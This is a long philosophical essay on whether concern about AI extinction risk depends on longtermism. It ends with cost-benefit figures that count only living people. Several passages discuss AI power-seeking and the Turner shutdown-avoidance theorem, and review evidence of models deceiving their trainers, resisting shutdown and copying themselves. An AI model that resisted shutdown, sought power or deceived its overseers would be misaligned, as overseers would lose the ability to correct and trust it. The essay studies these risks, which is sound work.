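So the perils have to end soon, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting this and finds none of them convincing. Humanity might grow wiser, for instance by acting together instead of as rival nations, but some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so unification could make safety at most twenty times more important to their governments. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but the economic model behind this hope treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but less so from a superintelligence, which could presumably overpower a small colony on Mars after taking control of Earth.

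Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that longtermists needn't show that the hypothesis is true or even likely, because a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. This is correct on Thorstad's own figures. Without a time of perils, the 10% cut is worth 0.1 centuries, and a 1% credence in the most favourable case in the table adds another 1.6 centuries. The favourable case contributes more than the rest of the calculation if its probability is above roughly one in 1,600.

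Thorstad replied in December 2025, in the blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that nobody is entitled to assume a probability of 1%. He argued that anyone can invent a scenario with huge stakes, and gave the example of a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give it a probability below $10^{-100}$. He considers the time of perils less silly, but the versions that produce very large values combine several strong claims: that risk is now 10–20% per century, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay there for perhaps a million years. He sees no reason why the probability that all of these are true should be near 1%, or even near $10^{-15}$. Chappell responded in the comments that the carols scenario is far less credible than the time of perils. He added that he had been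 criticising an earlier paper, which called the case for the hypothesis inconclusive without arguing that its probability was negligible.

Chappell's argument about the paper is stronger, since an inconclusive case for a time of perils is compatible with a probability of 1% or 30%. Thorstad is right that the probability needs support. AI may provide some, because its risk seems unlikely to stay constant from century to century. Nuclear weapons endanger people for as long as they exist, but superintelligence might arrive only once, and people who came through that safely might not face the same danger again. A well-behaved superintelligence might also suppress other dangers. *High risk, low reward* mentions this last possibility in a note but sets it aside as too large a subject for one paper, so it leaves out perhaps the most important reason to believe in a time of perils.

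The outcome of this dispute changes only $F$. Someone can care about the 80 million expected deaths without taking a view on the next million years.

### Objections that can reach the living

Some objections are harder to confine to $F$. Critics of longtermism often say that nobody can predict the effects of an action thousands of years from now. Chappell thinks this reasoning would rule out too much. He says that whoever invented the paperclip very probably raised the total number of paperclip-shaped things, past and future, and that principles ruling out even this expectation would also rule out almost every contestable belief. But even if the critics are right about effects that distant, their objection doesn't cover everyone's death within the next few decades.

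Unpredictability can still affect the value of a precaution, because a precaution meant to lower $p$ might raise it. *High risk, low reward* gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth, which could also deflect them towards it. Ord, who takes existential risk very seriously, thinks researching this technology would be a bad idea. AI safety has a similar problem if, as Gebru claims, people who feared AGI founded the companies that are now racing to build it. This is a reason to doubt particular precautions, whether or not future people matter morally.

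Distrust of tiny probabilities of vast value applies to the argument of Gebru's acquaintance, who spoke of a long row of zeros, but not to a 1% chance of extinction from AI. Some thinkers hold that we should ignore any probability below a certain threshold. *Epistemics (Part 10)* mentions thresholds of about $10^{-5}$ from Condorcet, $10^{-6}$ from Borel and $5 \times 10^{-16}$ from the philosopher Bradley Monton. A 1% chance is far above all of them. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading defenders of longtermism, point out that people wear seat belts against a risk of death of about one in a million, which is the risk from driving 500 miles. At that rate, a 1% risk is equivalent to driving five million miles.

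The objection has more force against the probability that a particular measure will succeed. Greaves and MacAskill suggest, as a lower bound, a one in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. That probability is at Condorcet's threshold. But if the catastrophe is extinction and only living people count, the expected benefit is 80,000 lives, which is large but not astronomical. The original argument was suspicious because it used an enormous $F$ to make up for a tiny probability, and this calculation has no $F$. It also multiplies together fewer doubtful claims. Thorstad thinks longtermists repeatedly appeal to small chances that they are right about population growth, the time of perils and moral theory, and that multiplying these chances together uses up the orders of magnitude in their estimates. A case built on $D$ needs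 none of these claims.

The charge that longtermism excuses atrocities is an objection to the rule of always choosing whatever has the highest expected value, not to $p$, $D$ or $F$. Someone who followed this rule without exception, and set $F$ at $10^{16}$ lives, could justify killing almost everyone to remove a 1% risk of extinction if the survivors could rebuild. Setting $F$ to zero makes the rule less dangerous, but the same person would still kill up to 80 million people to save 80 million in expectation.

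This objection also applies to AI extinction risk, but we can meet it by changing the rule. Greaves and MacAskill restrict their argument to decisions with "no serious side-constraints". Side-constraints are rules, such as the ban on killing innocent people, that hold even when breaking them would do more good. Anyone worried about AI can accept the same restriction and still support safety tests or a limit on training. Other objections on Thorstad's list appeal to duties, such as making reparations for past wrongs, that compete with future people for our resources and could compete with AI safety too. These duties may change how much we should spend on preventing extinction, but someone who owes reparations still has reason to prevent it.

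### Doubts about the probability

Doubts about $p$ are different because $p$ multiplies both terms, so they weaken the concern for everyone, though not equally. If $p$ falls from 10% to 0.01%, the expected loss among living people falls from 800 million to 800,000. A longtermist who sets $F$ at $10^{16}$ still expects a loss of a trillion lives. Critics who want to reduce concern about AI extinction therefore do better to argue that $p$ is low than to argue against longtermism, and their arguments will most affect people who count only the living.

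Much of the case for a high $p$ relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A machine can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off, so even a coffee-fetching machine has a reason to avoid this. It can also use money, information and computing power. The researcher Joe Carlsmith turned the idea into an argument with six claims, all to hold by 2070:

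1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

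By this route, $p$ can't be higher than the probability of the least likely claim. It may be much lower, because people could lose power and still survive.

Another of Thorstad's papers, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concentrates on the fourth claim. He agrees that power would help an agent achieve many goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to work, AI systems have to seek power and also care so little about the consequences that they would take it from everyone.

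Thorstad doubts that ordinary misalignment goes that far. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. Researchers have found systems that learned the wrong goal. One was supposed to minimise the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head. But these systems were simple, and language models understand a great deal about what people want. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

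The paper also criticises a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which supporters of the argument often cite. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or enter a room from which it can reach either of two others. If three different rewards are assigned to these states at random, the best one will be reachable from the room two times out of three. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result, that having more options tends to be better, and infer that most agents would avoid being shut down.

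Thorstad has three replies. First, avoiding shutdown falls far short of seizing control of the world. Second, the result depends on how one draws the diagram. If designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there and stay. Either this is an easy solution to the danger, or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. Third, rewards in training aren't random. A decently brought-up person isn't likely to harm an old lady who wants to cross the road just because there are many ways to harm her and few ways to help her.

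The best reply to this scepticism is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which answers an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. Tarsney models an agent that faces a branching series of choices and has goals drawn at random, to represent our ignorance of what it wants. He concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this often predicts little, because in many situations nobody can tell which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. The prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it prefers, whatever that is. This case matters because people fear that a superintelligence could obtain near-absolute power.

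Tarsney defends only one premise and is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument, since alignment may turn out to be easy. He also assumes that goals are random, which presupposes an answer to part of what Thorstad disputes, namely how far training narrows the range of goals a system could end up with. Thorstad, however, asks for more than Carlsmith's argument needs. He looks for evidence that a *wide range* of intelligent agents would go to catastrophic lengths, but Carlsmith's fourth claim is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power. If companies deploy millions of agents, a rare failure could be enough. Thorstad's objections are a good reason to reject the view that catastrophe is the default outcome, but they don't show that $p$ is below 1%.

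Experiments haven't settled the matter either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the theoretical argument for catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs substantial extra assumptions and the empirical argument needs substantially more evidence. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier observations of self-preservation as "singular, often qualitative".

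In the broadest review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to a loss of control. They assessed whether each test measured the right thing, covered enough of it and would generalise to real use. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality rather than a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, including demonstrations of models that pretended to share their trainers' aims. The two studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves without help gave conflicting results. The evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, was slightly negative on balance.

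None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. That may never change for the most dangerous abilities, because a responsible researcher can't release a system to see whether it escapes. The review also covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it isn't evidence about the agents that companies have deployed since. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence still. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to rely more on tests of how models behave than on what models report about themselves, and a system can give the right moral answer in conversation but fail to act on it during a task.

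### What longtermism loses without AI risk

If Thorstad's doubts about AI are justified, they are also a problem for longtermists, who need something that people can do now to improve the far future. Their most popular suggestion is reducing existential risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports Ord's estimate that unaligned AI has about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. He puts the risk from all causes together at one in six, or about 17%, with only about one in ten thousand from natural disasters and one in a thousand from climate change. Without AI, the total would fall to about 7%, much of it from engineered diseases.

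A longtermist could still work on those diseases, and the belief that future people matter would be no less true. But more than half of the danger Ord wants people to reduce would be gone, along with the hope that a friendly superintelligence might end the time of perils. Thorstad writes that such doubts "may make it relatively more attractive to address other causes", such as poverty and global health. In practice, longtermism depends more on AI risk than concern about AI risk depends on longtermism, since rejecting longtermism leaves all 80 million expected deaths in the calculation.

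People can therefore combine the two views in four ways. Ord accepts both. Gebru rejects longtermism and dismisses talk of superintelligence as hype, while Torres rejects longtermism but still thinks human extinction would be terrible and should be prevented. Hinton and Bengio also warn of extinction from outside the longtermist movement, but they are less clear examples than Torres because people outside the movement may still accept its central claim. Longtermists who think AI extinction deserves little attention are the hardest to find. Tarsney, whom *High risk, low reward* cites among the philosophers who identify as longtermists, comes nearest, but he is undecided about the power-seeking argument.

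| | AI extinction risk deserves major action | AI extinction risk does not deserve major action |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts longtermism** | Ord | No clear example; Tarsney is undecided |
| **Rejects longtermism** | Torres | Gebru |

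## Critics of longtermism who still take AI extinction seriously

Torres rejects longtermism and wants a permanent ban on building superintelligence. Other writers say only that the case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on longtermism, which longtermists can also accept. Hinton, Bengio and several researchers at AI companies have warned about extinction too, but their warnings don't show that they hold either view.

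### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks why it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone. Torres thinks this would obviously be bad, and writes that only "misanthropic ghouls and deranged sadists" would suggest otherwise. But people who agree have different reasons, which Torres separates by distinguishing going extinct, the process in which people die out, from being extinct, the condition that follows. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. Someone might dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or might dread both.

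Nearly everyone accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that human extinction would be bad *at least* insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. On an equivalence view, it would be bad *only* for those reasons, so extinction raises no moral problem of its own, and the word "extinction" just marks the highest death toll a catastrophe could have. If everyone freely decided not to have children and the last generation died of old age, then on this view nothing bad would have happened.

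On a further-loss view, humanity's absence is bad in itself, so even a voluntary and painless extinction would be bad. Torres thinks the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick was probably the first to state this view. Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, because of the suffering in human life or the damage people do to other species. Most still accept the consensus view that killing everyone would be wrong. The philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, approves of extinction only if it comes from people choosing not to have children. The Gaia Liberation Front, which advocates killing everyone for the sake of the biosphere, is a rare exception.

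| View | If AI kills everyone | If everyone chooses not to have children | Effect of there being nobody left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad | Not bad | None |
| Further-loss | Very bad | Still very bad | Makes things worse |
| Pro-extinctionist (most versions) | Very bad | Good | Makes things better |

The views differ most over the last 1% of deaths. A disaster that killed 99% of 8.3 billion people would kill about 8.2 billion, and killing the rest would add 83 million. If badness rises in proportion to deaths, an equivalence theorist must say extinction is only about 1% worse than the 99% disaster. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who made this comparison famous, thought the step from 99% to 100% was much bigger than the step from peace to 99%, because it also removes everything that would have come later. With $10^{58}$ possible future people, the missing lives outnumber the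 deaths by about $10^{48}$ to one.

However, further-loss views don't require such enormous numbers. Torres notes that someone may judge the additional loss to be moderate. Such a person can regret humanity's absence without being a longtermist.

People who say they want to prevent human extinction may also mean different things by "human". Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Greaves and MacAskill include any descendants with at least comparable moral status to ours, even if they aren't biological. Under these definitions, a superintelligence that killed every member of our species and took our place might not have caused human extinction. In *A Tale of Two Extinctions* (Truthdig, June 2025), Torres calls the disappearance of our species "terminal extinction" and its disappearance without successors "final extinction".

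Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley fear only final extinction and would be content for machines to replace us. Derek Shiller, for one, has openly argued that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources. The charge is harder to apply to Ord, who writes that reaching our full potential would probably involve becoming something beyond present humanity. Torres concedes that Ord never says our species should then die out, but expects that it would anyway, because we would be using resources that our successors could put to better use. Ord can keep his ideal without accepting that prediction.

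Even if Torres is wrong about Ord, someone who cares only about people now alive has a reason to fear AI that some longtermists lack. If the value of all good lives is added together, enough happy machines could outweigh eight billion deaths, even though the machines could do nothing for the people who died.

### Why an equivalence theorist would fear extinction

Torres describes themself as an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications". In a note, Torres says equivalence views seem the most correct, but their position draws on all three kinds of view. They sympathise with a further-loss view they call humanism. They also share the pessimists' belief that suffering counts for more than happiness, but they don't want humanity to end.

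The equivalence view doesn't need those additions to treat extinction as the worst possible catastrophe. Its difficulty is that nobody can imagine eight billion deaths. Torres cites research on psychic numbing, in which people feel less empathy for victims as their number grows. The difference between three and four deaths in a murder spree feels large, but the difference between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724 deaths in a war feels like nothing, although each is one person's life. If our feelings are this unreliable, someone who finds eight billion deaths an inadequate reason for alarm, and looks for a larger number, may simply not have grasped how bad eight billion deaths would be.

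Torres also describes a harm that comes only with extinction. People in a disaster comfort one another by saying it isn't the end of the world. If they knew it was the end, they might suffer a despair that lesser disasters don't cause. Torres calls this the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis and finds it in Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), whose narrator outlives everyone else in a pandemic. The people who despair are alive at the time, so an equivalence theorist can count their suffering along with the deaths.

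The equivalence view is harder to accept if a machine kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Nobody would suffer, so the only harm would be that people died early. The ancient philosopher Epicurus held that death doesn't harm the person who dies, and an equivalence theorist who agreed with him would have to conclude that nothing bad had happened. Most people will take this as a reason to disagree with Epicurus. If he is wrong, instant extinction would harm eight billion people, whatever we think about people who will never be born.

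### Torres on the probability of extinction

Torres's statements about the danger from AI have varied more than Torres's ethics. In *How AI could accidentally extinguish humankind*, published in the Washington Post on 31 August, Torres (2022) warned that a superintelligence could wipe us out by mistake. A machine told to establish world peace might launch every nuclear weapon, since there can be no war without people. Its programmers could forbid that plan, but they couldn't foresee the next one. Researchers had already failed to foresee the strategies that much simpler programs would use to win at hide-and-seek and the Atari game Q*bert. The machine would also try to stop us from unplugging it. Torres concluded that AI research must slow down or even pause, and that governments should enforce this if researchers wouldn't do it themselves.

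By then Torres had been attacking longtermism in print for about a year. They later told a reporter that it rested on the kind of principles people had used to justify mass murder and genocide, according to the Taipei Times. Torres's Washington Post article makes no appeal to future generations. It is also more cautious than its reputation suggests. Tangermann's report on it, *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, changed Torres's "could" to "likely" in the headline. Torres had ended the article by admitting that superintelligence might turn out to be harmless or impossible, and that neither they nor the sceptics could predict the future.

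Torres has since sounded more doubtful. When a report suggested that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of extinction, Torres encouraged people not to panic, according to Case Western Reserve University's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*. Torres expresses doubt most clearly in the paper on going extinct, submitted in July 2024 and published in July 2025. Torres is "quite skeptical" of the "AI doomer" stance, and endorses neither the scenario the paper examines nor the arguments behind it.

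A footnote to the paper dismisses *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence could lead to catastrophe, as mostly science fiction. Torres points out that each added detail makes a story more believable but less likely to be true. For example, if each of a story's ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. This is a good reason not to believe any particular story in full, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI could kill everyone, because many different stories could end that way.

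Three months after the paper appeared, Torres reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the review, published in Truthdig as *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres agreed that an uncontrollable superintelligence "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default", but said we are nowhere close to building one. Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers could in principle learn to control such a machine. Torres sees no reason to believe this, because the machine would keep rewriting itself and every new version would have to be as safe as the last. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to halt development until somebody knows how to build superintelligence safely, while Torres wants a permanent ban.

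These statements conflict much less than they appear to if we separate the chance that someone builds a superintelligence from the chance that it would then kill everyone. Torres doesn't give figures, but a person who put the first chance at 2% over the next decade and the second at 90% would put the overall risk at 1.8%. That person could doubt predictions of imminent doom and still fear superintelligence. Torres's relative calm therefore depends heavily on their view that superintelligence is a long way off. If it were close, their own premises would make the danger severe.

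Some tension remains, because the paper distances Torres from instrumental convergence, which the Washington Post article had used to explain why a machine would resist us. The review relies mainly on a comparison with ants instead. People destroy ant colonies to build roads without any ill will toward the ants, and Torres thinks a machine far more capable than us could destroy us as carelessly.

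Torres also has reasons for a ban that don't depend on the risk of losing control. They believe even a controllable superintelligence would lead to posthumans replacing us. One study estimates that roughly $1.5 trillion went into the race in 2025, and Torres would rather that money had gone to things like ecosystems, poverty and health care. A month after the review, Jacobin (2025) described Torres's view that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans. Torres still cares about future humans, and the review gives their well-being as one reason to stop.

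### Contractualism and *Democratising Risk*

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a conclusion like Torres's without adding up good and bad consequences. She relies on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong, roughly, if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Since people who never exist can't reject anything, she infers, in a sentence Torres quotes from her 2017 article *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, that it wouldn't be wrong to allow extinction if this had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of current people. On her account, what can make extinction wrong is its effect on the people who live through it, including their pain, early deaths and distress at knowing that everything is about to end.

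A contractualist, like someone who starts from rights, can object when a company exposes people to a danger they never agreed to. But contractualists usually compare objections one person at a time rather than adding them together, so eight billion people who each face a 1% chance of death have no stronger complaint than one person who faces it alone. Contractualists also disagree about whether to judge a risky policy by each person's chance of harm or by the harm its eventual victims suffer. A large enough benefit to the same person might outweigh a 1% chance of death, but hardly anything could outweigh the death itself. Finneron-Burns's account is therefore clearer about why it would be wrong to kill everyone than about how much risk a regulator should allow.

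Her account also permits voluntary extinction. In 1967, the philosopher Jan Narveson likewise concluded that we have no duty to keep the species going, based on a form of utilitarianism that counts only effects on people who exist. Readers who find this hard to believe probably hold some further-loss view. They can oppose dangerous AI without settling whether voluntary extinction would be wrong, because extinction caused by AI would be involuntary.

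Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, criticise longtermism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They argue that this approach needlessly ties research on extinction to a moral outlook that few people share, and that it can encourage dangerous measures in the name of safety. But they consider it vital to study possible global catastrophes, and they want a much wider range of people to help decide which risks are acceptable. Because they discuss catastrophes in general, their paper supports research on extinction risk from AI but doesn't show that AI is likely to cause extinction.

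Cremer and Kemp's proposal would remove one reason for the suspicion behind the TESCREAL thesis. If people with no interest in colonising space examined the same risks and still found them serious, critics could no longer attribute the findings to enthusiasm for it.

### Longtermism as an unnecessary premise

In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (Slow Boring, 2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias argues that the name misdescribes what people worried about AI believe, though he doesn't object to caring about the far future. These people claim there is a significant chance that AI research will lead to human extinction within 20 to 40 years. That claim about AI is very controversial, but adding that we should try hard to prevent extinction doesn't make it more so. Even someone who cares only about their family, their town or the arts would want to prevent it.

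Yglesias compares the situation to finding a new malaria parasite while working on a programme that gives out bed nets. If the parasite was likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive, the important thing would be to convince others that it was real, and they wouldn't first need to accept the worldview that had led somebody to investigate it. The analogy is imperfect because biologists could examine the parasite, but nobody can examine a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

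Another of Yglesias's examples shows when future lives do make a difference. Suppose that climate change has a 0.001% chance of causing extinction, and that killing half of humanity would reduce this to 0.0001%. Under a certain kind of longtermist logic, the killing would be the right choice. With 8 billion people alive, the reduction would save 72,000 of them in expectation, but the killing would end 4 billion lives, so nobody who counts only the living would consider it. Yglesias argues that people worried about AI aren't reasoning like this, because they believe the danger is large and near.

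Eli Lifland tested such arguments and concluded that we need to consider future people in order to *prioritise* existential risk. In Slow Boring, Yglesias replies that the idea of a single top priority is "a little bit fake". He writes five columns a week, and says that devoting all of them to AI would bore his readers without making anyone safer. He also gives 10% of his subscription revenue to global health. He argues that giving one cause more attention needn't take attention from another, and cites a chart suggesting that money for catastrophic risks had added to effective altruists' funding for global health, not replaced it.

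This reply works for a columnist who soon runs out of useful things to say about AI, but less well for a government or large foundation that has to choose which cause gets another billion dollars. Lifland's and Yglesias's conclusions are still compatible, because the deaths of living people might justify major action on AI without making it the best use of every additional dollar. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case to Yglesias's in the same year, and Shulman and Thornley support theirs with cost-benefit calculations. None of these arguments requires rejecting longtermism.

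Some effective altruists give future people little or no weight and still take the danger seriously. For one of them, who has the technical skills for AI safety work, leaving out future generations affected the choice of what to work on more than the level of concern. This person put the chance of extinction from AI at between 1% and 5% over 30 years. They calculated that lowering the risk by one part in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, and decided they could probably do more good over a career in some other way. They also preferred to work on problems that mainly affect the poor, and feared that most technical safety research speeds up AI and so might bring extinction closer. They thought slowing AI down through policy was the best hope and would happily have written to their representative in Congress about it.

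If people's ethics and their forecasts were independent, person-affecting views would be as common among people who fear AI as among those who don't. But there is a legitimate reason to expect some association between longtermism and fear of AI. Longtermism is easier to put into practice if there is a large danger to reduce now, so someone who becomes convinced of the danger has a reason to take longtermism more seriously. A strong association therefore doesn't by itself show that one belief is producing the other for bad reasons.

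### Warnings from people who haven't rejected longtermism

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger supported him and added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, May 2026) describes Bengio's warning about machines that develop their own preservation goals. Hinton has said that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of the risk when he called for government action.

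These warnings concern people alive now, or machines that could escape human control. That doesn't show that Coxon, Hubinger, Bengio or Hinton rejects longtermism, and any of them might think that the loss of future generations would make extinction much worse.

Soares argues similarly in *Superinteligência fora de controle pode ser mais perigosa que arma nuclear* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame. He compares humanity to passengers on a bus heading for a cliff. Somebody might survive the fall, perhaps because a tree broke it, but sensible passengers would stop the bus before debating the exact odds. He wants an international ban on building superintelligence while our scientific understanding of AI remains anywhere near as poor as it is now. The danger to the passengers' own lives is reason enough to stop the bus, so his comparison doesn't depend on concern for future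 generations.

It would still be a mistake to count Soares and Yudkowsky among longtermism's critics. Truthdig's review of their book quotes a 2024 statement from their institute that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and would waste a great deal of potential. Yudkowsky has also said that he would accept the sacrifice of all humanity if it were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun, though he insisted that we don't face this choice. Torres selected these remarks to discredit him, but they do suggest that Yudkowsky places a very high value on a future without us. Valuing such a future doesn't amount to saying that the far future should be a key moral priority, but it is even further from rejecting that idea.

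### Reasons that do not add up future lives

Several philosophers think that human extinction would be bad for reasons that don't depend on how many people might have lived. Most of these reasons support further-loss views, so people who find the equivalence view too narrow and longtermist calculations too extravagant can still accept them.

Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), argues that our own projects depend on people living after us. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. Someone searching for a cure for cancer might then see little point in continuing. Torres places Scheffler among the writers who expect that knowing extinction was imminent would make many people despondent and detach them from much of what gives their lives value.

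If Scheffler is right, people alive today have a self-interested reason to want humanity to continue. Even a strict equivalence theorist can count the despondency he predicts as a harm to the living. But a machine that killed everyone without warning wouldn't cause that despondency, while a false but widespread belief that AI was about to end the world could. People who warn of extinction therefore have a reason to be careful about how confident they sound. Scheffler's prediction is also open to doubt. Susan Wolf replied that people who faced the end together might still find it worthwhile to care for and comfort one another, and many pleasures, such as music or a good meal, don't obviously depend on posterity.

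Another of Scheffler's arguments doesn't depend on how anyone would feel. He thinks that valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. People who value singing, dancing, jokes and acts of kindness therefore have a reason to regret an event that would end all of these forever. The narrator of Shelley's *The Last Man* similarly mourns philosophy, painting and the theatre along with the people. On this argument, a future with a few million people might preserve most of what we value, and multiplying the population by a trillion wouldn't preserve a trillion times as much. An equivalence theorist will reply that we value jokes because people enjoy them, and that after extinction no one would be left to miss them.

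Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about technology, argued that we have a duty not to destroy the future possibility of human life. He based this duty on our capacity to take moral responsibility for our actions, which, as far as we know, only humans have. He called us "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world" and thought that morality itself would vanish with us. Ord similarly argues that if we are alone in the universe, our extinction would remove the only beings who could ever choose something because it was right.

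Jonas's duty concerns whether responsible beings exist, so it makes no difference whether there are ten billion of them or $10^{58}$. Extinction would violate this duty whether or not people consented to it. A catastrophe that killed almost everyone but left a stable group of survivors would not, so we need ordinary reasons about death and suffering to explain why that would be wrong. Critics can also ask who would be wronged if the duty was broken, since nobody would be left to complain. And if a machine could be morally responsible, its existence might fulfill the duty even after it killed us. Jonas's admirers could reply that a machine that murders eight billion people is unlikely to qualify as a responsible being, or that he was defending human life in particular. But his argument from responsibility doesn't obviously exclude a machine successor that behaved better.

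Other philosophers argue that extinction would be bad because it would permanently end projects that humanity has begun but no single generation can complete, such as a full scientific theory of the universe. Torres quotes a 1971 article by I. F. Clarke that adds world peace, universal prosperity and the rule of law. This argument limits the loss, because a finished project gives no further reason to keep going, and one that people could never finish gives only a weak reason to keep trying. It is also unclear why leaving a project unfinished should matter so much. People abandon novels and cathedrals without wronging anyone, and a superintelligence might complete our physics more quickly than we would. World peace is different, because only living people can enjoy it.

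The last group of reasons concerns the past. Many artists, scientists and politicians have hoped to be remembered, and extinction would defeat that hope for all of them. The philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear weapons, said that the dead would then suffer a "second death", after which it would be as if they had never been. Ord draws on Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. Earlier generations left us medicine, laws and languages. We can't give them anything in return, so perhaps we should pass on what we received.

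These arguments count people who really existed, so they avoid the objection that merely possible people have no claims on us. But they raise the question of whether anything can harm or benefit the dead. Anders also exaggerates, since it would remain true that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* even if nobody was left to know it. And most people are forgotten within a few generations anyway, so extinction would inflict a second death only on the small minority who are still remembered. The argument from inheritance covers more people, because those whose names nobody knows also built roads and bred crops. But a gift doesn't always create a duty to pass it on, and someone who accepts Burke's partnership could still think a generation that freely chose to have no children had broken no promise. It would be much harder to defend a company that risked everyone's life without asking.

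## What cost-benefit analysis says when only living people count

A government convinced that it should fear extinction still has to decide whether to spend $1 billion or $1 trillion on preventing it. Governments usually make such decisions about road barriers and clean air by putting a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The same method works for AI extinction risk, and it doesn't require counting people who may never be born.

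### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death, about $10 million in the United States. Economists estimate it from what people pay to make themselves slightly safer. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. This doesn't imply that any of them would accept $10 million to be killed.

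To value a statistical life, European agencies tend to ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. American agencies rely mainly on wages, measuring how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work such as servicing nuclear reactors. Shulman and Thornley report that in 2021 the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million and the Environmental Protection Agency at about $12.2 million. The Department of Transportation also uses a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million to allow for uncertainty.

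An agency multiplies the dollar value it assigns to preventing one death by the number of deaths it expects a rule to prevent, discounts benefits that arrive later, and compares the result with the rule's cost. Executive orders have required American agencies to do this for major regulations since the Reagan administration. Applying the same test to AI would therefore extend a familiar procedure and wouldn't require the government to adopt a new moral theory.

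### The risk to one American

Shulman and Thornley apply the test to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They take their probabilities for the next hundred years from Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. His figure for AI combines a 50% chance that someone builds human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if they do. If the three dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of them strikes is

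$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 17\%.$$

Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85% per decade. The world's population should stay below nine billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed five billion would kill at least five-ninths of everyone. That gives each American a 1.03% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years. Allowing for people who die of something else first lowers this to about 1%, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

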